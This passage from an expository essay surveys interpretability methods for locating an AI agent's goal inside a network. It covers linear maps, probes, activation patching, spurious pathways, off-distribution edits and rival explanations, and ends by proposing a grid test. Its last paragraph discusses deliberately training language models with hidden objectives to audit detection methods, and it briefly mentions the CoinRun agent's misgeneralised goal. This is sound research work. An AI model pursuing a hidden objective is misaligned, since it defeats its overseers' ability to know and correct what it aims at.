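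Most researchers allow only linear maps, and there is a reasonable argument for this. A layer in a network typically starts by multiplying the activations by a matrix, so later layers can easily use information that lies along a direction in activation space. A map that isolates such a direction is probably close to the way the network uses the information. The experiments on Pythia also fit this argument. Linear maps scored well only once the model had nearly finished learning the task, while complex maps scored well regardless of how much it had learned. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear representations, but that they can't formally justify the intuition.

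Geiger and colleagues list studies that used linear maps to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and several other tasks. These studies are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers assumed the variables were encoded linearly and so wouldn't have found any that weren't.

There are also known exceptions. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. In some of these networks, a vector's direction encoded the symbol and its length encoded the symbol's position in the sequence. Both occurrences of a repeated symbol then lie on the same line, so no rotation can separate them. But a linear search can also fail because the researchers chose the wrong variables. Another group concluded that a model trained on the board game Othello represented the board non-linearly, but later work recovered the board with linear maps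 by describing each piece as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white.

It isn't clear how common such exceptions are in large language models. Sutter and colleagues see strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and mention work showing that language models place the days of the week on a circle. Geiger and colleagues say there is no known case of a non-linear causal variable in a large pretrained language model. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as non-linear. If a variable can have more than one coordinate, a linear map is enough for the circle, because a rotation can isolate the plane that contains it and researchers can then exchange both coordinates together.

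Linear maps can be too permissive as well. In the experiments with Pythia, they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Other researchers have got above-chance scores from linear maps on random networks. Makelov and colleagues showed that changing a linear subspace can alter behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, without controlling the variable the subspace was supposed to hold. Geiger and others dispute how serious this problem is.

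Linear maps still look like the best starting point for identifying goals, as long as researchers compare the results with an untrained network and test them in new situations. A rule that only linearly encoded states can be goals would be harder to defend, because an agent could guide its actions by a target stored in the lengths of its vectors, as positions are in Csordás's networks, and it would head for the coin just as reliably.

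## Looking for the role inside a trained network

A laboratory that has written down the clauses of a goal and fixed its allowed maps can start searching the network. Most searches begin with *decoding*, which means training a probe, for example to read the position of a coin. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) gives three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input:

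- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses this information to do its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding takes these conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and treats them as parts of a definition, not a complete one. Decoding tests only the first condition. For example, a probe could decode the coin's position perfectly from the reflex's camera, even though the camera doesn't affect what the reflex does.

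### What a probe can read

Harding measures information by how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the property:

$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h).$$

*H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property *Z* when the activations *h* are unknown, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. A probe's expected loss is at least *H*(*Z* | *h*), so subtracting that loss from *H*(*Z*) gives a lower bound on the information the activations carry about *Z*. If the coin is equally likely to be on the left or the right, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the coin's side.

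Arghal and colleagues trained probes on activations from GPT-OSS-20B, the language model they had instructed to cross a grid to a goal square. They recorded the activations just before the model began its written reasoning and just after it finished. Given the activations and a cell's coordinates, each probe predicted whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Using the activations from before reasoning, a small neural-network probe classified about 70% of cells correctly. On 11-by-11 grids its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The neural-network probe tended to mark several neighbouring cells as the goal, but its top prediction was on average less than two squares from the true position, even on 15-by-15 grids.

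Researchers using only linear maps would have missed much of this information. But the stronger probe may be computing some of it rather than reading it from the model, and running the probe on an untrained copy of the model would show how much.

A bigger problem with finding a goal this way is that the probe decodes where the goal square is. In the corridor theory, that location belongs to the map state, while the target state is whatever makes the model head for that square rather than another object. Every prompt told the model to reach the goal square, so its assigned target never varied, and a probe can't learn to detect something that never changes.

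Arghal and colleagues also used the decoded maps to explain the model's mistakes, by comparing its moves with the best moves on each map. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one. They conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

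This is the right comparison, since the moves a goal leads to depend on the map. But the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did at every grid size, and we would expect the opposite if the decoded map guided the model. Arghal and colleagues think this happened because they reduced a blurred position to a single cell. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps did better than the real grid. However, allowing more positions also gives any move more chances to count as optimal.

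Another of their probes was trained to predict the model's next ten moves at once. With activations recorded after the model had finished reasoning, the best version got the first move right 66.5% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. The best result for getting all of the first five moves right was 7.3%, with activations recorded before reasoning, against about 0.1% for guessing. However, a probe could beat guessing by learning that efficient paths rarely turn back on themselves, without learning anything about the model's plan.

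### Whether the network uses it

Harding proposes testing whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it from the activations, leaving everything else in them unchanged, and checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way. In an example from one of Harding's reviewers, a model has to continue the phrase "the man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the model relies on information about whether the subject is singular, erasing that information should move both probabilities towards 50%. If the model instead gave "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the edit would have changed its answer without showing that it relied on whether the subject is singular.

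Editing one property without changing others is difficult because the same activations usually carry information about several. Harding imagines an edit that is meant to erase whether each noun is singular or plural but also scrambles the model's information about the sentence's grammatical structure. The model then assigns "wave" and "waves" equal probability, as the researchers predicted, but perhaps because of the scrambled structure. Harding suggests training probes for the other properties and checking that their readings barely change after the edit. Researchers can also compare the edit with random edits of the same size, and try it on inputs for which the property is irrelevant, where an edit to that property alone should not affect the output.

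When testing for a target state, it is most important to hold the agent's map of its environment fixed, because an edit that changes the coin's location on that map could redirect the agent without changing its goal.

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information in its activations by *activation patching*, an interchange intervention that copies activations directly, without an alignment map. They took pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal square, and kept only pairs where the best moves differed and the model chose correctly in both. Copying the activations of a single layer didn't change the model's move in any of 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once, either for the text of the grid or for the last token before the answer, always changed it. In 144 control cases where the model's move should have stayed the same, it did.

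These measurements illustrate how hard it is to isolate a variable that is spread over many parts of a network. Arghal and colleagues conclude, probably correctly, that the information guiding the move isn't confined to any one of the layers they tested. But their successful edits reveal little about where it is, because copying every layer's activations for the text of the grid is practically the same as showing the model the other grid, and any model that reads its input would respond to that.

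The failed edits are more informative. Just before the model began reasoning, a probe could decode the map fairly well from one layer, but editing that layer at that point didn't change the move. One likely reason is that the original grid was still in the prompt, so the model could use it again as it reasoned. The decoding results therefore support the clause that the layout affects a map state, but the experiments haven't located a map state that controls the move. They also didn't test the clauses about the target.

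Some networks have backups that are harder to spot. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues on language model components that are normally inactive in a task but take over when another component is disabled. Disabling the original component then seems to have little effect, even though the network had been relying on it. An intervention with little effect is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use a state, unless researchers have also looked for a backup and found none.

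### Can a goal be mistaken?

Harding proposes testing whether a network has got something wrong by correcting the relevant activations and seeing whether the output improves. Suppose BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher thinks this is because it represented "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, pushing the activations towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. Similarly, if a coin planner has a faulty camera, setting its map to the coin's true side should send it to the coin.

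Harding wants this condition because people who explain a model's behaviour usually want to explain its failures too. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so criteria for recognising representations don't need to mention misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also leaves it out, calling it redundant for its purposes.

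The condition fits maps better than goals. A map state can misrepresent where the coin is, but a target state doesn't describe the layout, so the agent can only fail to reach the target. In an agent that follows instructions, though, the target state can misrepresent the instruction. If a user asks for the key and the agent heads for the coin, correcting its target state should send it to the key. The CoinRun agent was given no instruction, and it went to the wall because of how it had been trained, not because any of its internal states misrepresented something.

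### Edits that open a new pathway

An edit can also have exactly the expected effect without the network normally using the edited state. Makelov and colleagues give an example with three hidden units. If the input is *x*, the units hold

$$h_1=x,\qquad h_2=0,\qquad h_3=x,$$

and the output is *y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which is just *x*. The third unit does all the work. The first carries the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0.

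Suppose a researcher guesses that the network stores its input in an equal mixture of *h*₁ and *h*₂, and tests this by copying the mixture from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. This adds 2 to each unit, so the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying *h*₃ would have given the same output. But the mixture carries information about the input only because of *h*₁, and it affects the output only because of *h*₂. Neither unit is part of the network's normal route from input to output.

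Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Their task was much like the one Sutter and colleagues used with Pythia. A sentence names two people and says that one of them gave something away, and the model has to supply the other person's name. It normally gets this right. Earlier research had found that certain components in layers 7 and 8 pass on which of the two names comes first, and that later components use this to pick the right name. It had also found no significant role for a block of 3,072 units in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues still searched these units for a single direction that would control the answer. They then did the same in the *residual stream*, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each edit removed. A figure above 100% means that the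 edited model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they copied from the other run | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 units | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in those units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, trimmed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, trimmed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying one direction had a large effect, but copying all the units, including that direction, slightly strengthened the right answer. This discrepancy suggests that something is wrong. At least three quarters of the dimensions in this block have no effect on anything later in the network. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, most of the effect disappeared, which confirms the problem. The direction in the residual stream lost little of its effect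 when they trimmed it in a similar way, as one would expect of a direction that the model really uses.

In the network with three units, the difference between the real route and the spurious one depends partly on the axes used to describe the hidden units. Makelov and colleagues show that with different axes, the mixture takes over the role of *h*₃, and the other two axes become the idle pair. The same change of axes in GPT-2 would require combining activations from separate components, which is much less natural. A definition of "goal" could exclude spurious routes by requiring that the state affect behaviour through a pathway that is also active in ordinary runs.

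Some experiments redirect an agent by editing its activations, as Mini and colleagues did with a maze-solving network in 2023. If the agent goes somewhere new after the edit, the edited activations may have held its target or its record of where the target was, or the edit may have opened a pathway that the agent doesn't normally use. The third possibility is plausible because Makelov and colleagues use the same kind of pathway to explain why other researchers could change a "fact" in a language model by editing weights that didn't seem to store it.

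### Activations that no input produces

Copying part of one run into another can also produce a combination that the network never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose the natural activations for one kind of input fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. They prove that this can happen with almost any shape other than a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also tested three common methods on language models, including the search for linear maps, and each produced activations whose distribution differed noticeably from the natural one.

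Unusual activations are often harmless. If later layers respond only to whether a number is positive or negative, an unusually large positive number has the same effect as an ordinary one. But unusual activations matter if they activate a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. They take the average difference between the two classes and add it to each of the two B inputs. The network now answers A both times, but for one of the inputs, the answer comes entirely from a unit that no natural input activates. Getting A both times therefore doesn't show that the researchers have found what distinguishes the classes.

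The side effects may not show up until later. In an extended version of this network, the edit seems harmless while a certain signal from the context is weak. When the signal is slightly stronger, the edited network chooses a third class, C, which a signal of that strength would never normally make it do. Similarly, an edited agent might go to the coin in every maze researchers try and then do something quite different in the next one.

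Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the edited activations depart from the natural ones, and repeating the intervention in varied contexts. They also tried training the map to produce activations close to natural ones that encode the same values. In an artificial task, this cut their measure of the departure from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. When they transferred maps to classes not used in the search, the maps with smaller departures were more accurate, and the size of the departure accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. That is a good reason to test a candidate target state in new situations, though they warn that a small departure doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

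The problem can't be avoided in a network with only one fixed goal. An end planner that has never had another target has no natural activations for "coin" to copy from another run, and any edit that makes it seek the coin puts it into a state it never enters by itself. The clauses about other targets are much easier to test on an agent that follows instructions, because it normally takes on different targets.

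### Too many explanations for one network

Even if a state passes all these checks, another state may pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough that they could list the possibilities. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 parts of the network that could each do the task perfectly alone. Each part had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates, for a total of 45,543.

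They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for the task and looking for groups of units that responded to interventions as the algorithms' inner variables would. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total. Unlike Sutter and colleagues, they didn't need to train elaborate alignment maps for this.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks in this part of the study had exactly one way of fitting an algorithm to the units, and none had exactly one interpretation. Almost all of these networks would therefore fail Lewis's strict rule that a theory must have exactly one realization.

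This task is close to the worst case, though. Apart from noise, it has only four possible inputs, so there are few inputs on which rival algorithms could differ. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of the same size to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, which suggests that more demanding tasks allow fewer rival explanations. But the problem remains in larger networks. In one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

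One response is that uniqueness doesn't matter. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict and control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so. They report that Wu and colleagues used this argument to defend the search for linear maps against criticism by Makelov and colleagues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require more of an explanation. They distinguish matching a network's outputs from matching its activations at every layer, and argue that each network has a single ideal explanation of its behaviour in terms of its internal structure. Méloux and colleagues suggest a related requirement, that an explanation also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Nobody has shown that either requirement would leave only one explanation in practice.

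For goals, it matters more how the remaining explanations differ. If two candidate target states differ only in which redundant copy they include, researchers can treat them as one, just as Butterfield and Gomes treat geometries that differ only in their units. But if one candidate makes the agent seek a key and the other makes it go to a certain square, researchers need a situation in which the two lead to different moves.

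### A test that a target state could fail

Such a situation is easy to build on a grid. Suppose a language-model agent can fetch a coin or a key on request. In the source run, the user asks for the key, which is on square X, to the agent's left. In the base run, the user asks for the coin. The coin is above the agent, the key is to its right, and square X is below the agent. The researchers then copy the candidate target state from the source run into the base run and watch the agent's first move.

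| First move after copying | What the copied state seems to hold |
|---|---|
| Up, towards the coin | nothing that controls the move here, unless a backup has overridden it |
| Left | the move from the source run |
| Down, towards X | the place where the key was |
| Right, towards the key | the kind of object to seek |

Only the move to the right fits the role of a target in the corridor theory, because a target has to send the agent wherever its map shows the object. If the researchers had used the same grid for both runs, the last three rows would all have predicted the same move. The full test would then have six steps:

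1. Write down the clauses, the move that each edit should produce, and the success rate that will count as a pass.
2. Fix the allowed maps.
3. Search for the target state on one set of grids.
4. Copy the state between runs on other grids, check that the agent's map stays the same, and repeat the edit without any part of it that later layers ignore.
5. Run the same search on an untrained copy of the network, and search for rival states that hold a move or a place.
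6. Predict what the edited agent will do in situations of a new kind, such as larger grids or grids with walls, before trying them.

The last step should include whole journeys, because a single redirected move is weak evidence of a goal. If someone moves the key after the edited agent has set off, the agent should change course.

The realization claim fails for a candidate state if the agent usually goes left or down after the copying, or if the edit works on the first set of grids but not on the new ones. A high score on the untrained copy would mean that the search had provided little support for the claim, though it wouldn't refute it.

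If the agent carries on towards the coin, the result is harder to interpret. Its target may be spread over several layers, as the information about the grid seemed to be in GPT-OSS-20B. The agent may also restore its old target by writing a sentence such as "I need to reach the coin" in its reasoning. The researchers can then edit more places at once, but they need to set a limit beforehand. If they replace the activations for the instruction in every layer, they have in effect changed the instruction, and they already know how the agent responds to that.

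This test would still be necessary if researchers found a plan inside a network. Arghal and colleagues cite studies by Bush and colleagues and by Taufeeque and colleagues as evidence of planning in other kinds of network. Taufeeque and colleagues studied one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. An agent trained only on Sokoban has the same aim in every level. Its plan could show which route it intends to take, and perhaps how it represents the level. But its aim might be built into the way it plans, with no separate state that anyone could change.

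Researchers can check the search method on a known target by training a model to have a hidden objective. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) discusses this kind of model. The test is imperfect because researchers who plant an objective choose training examples that bring it out clearly, while a goal that a network picked up by accident may be weaker and more mixed up with its other behavior. Planting several objectives of different strengths would help show how weak one can be before the method misses it.
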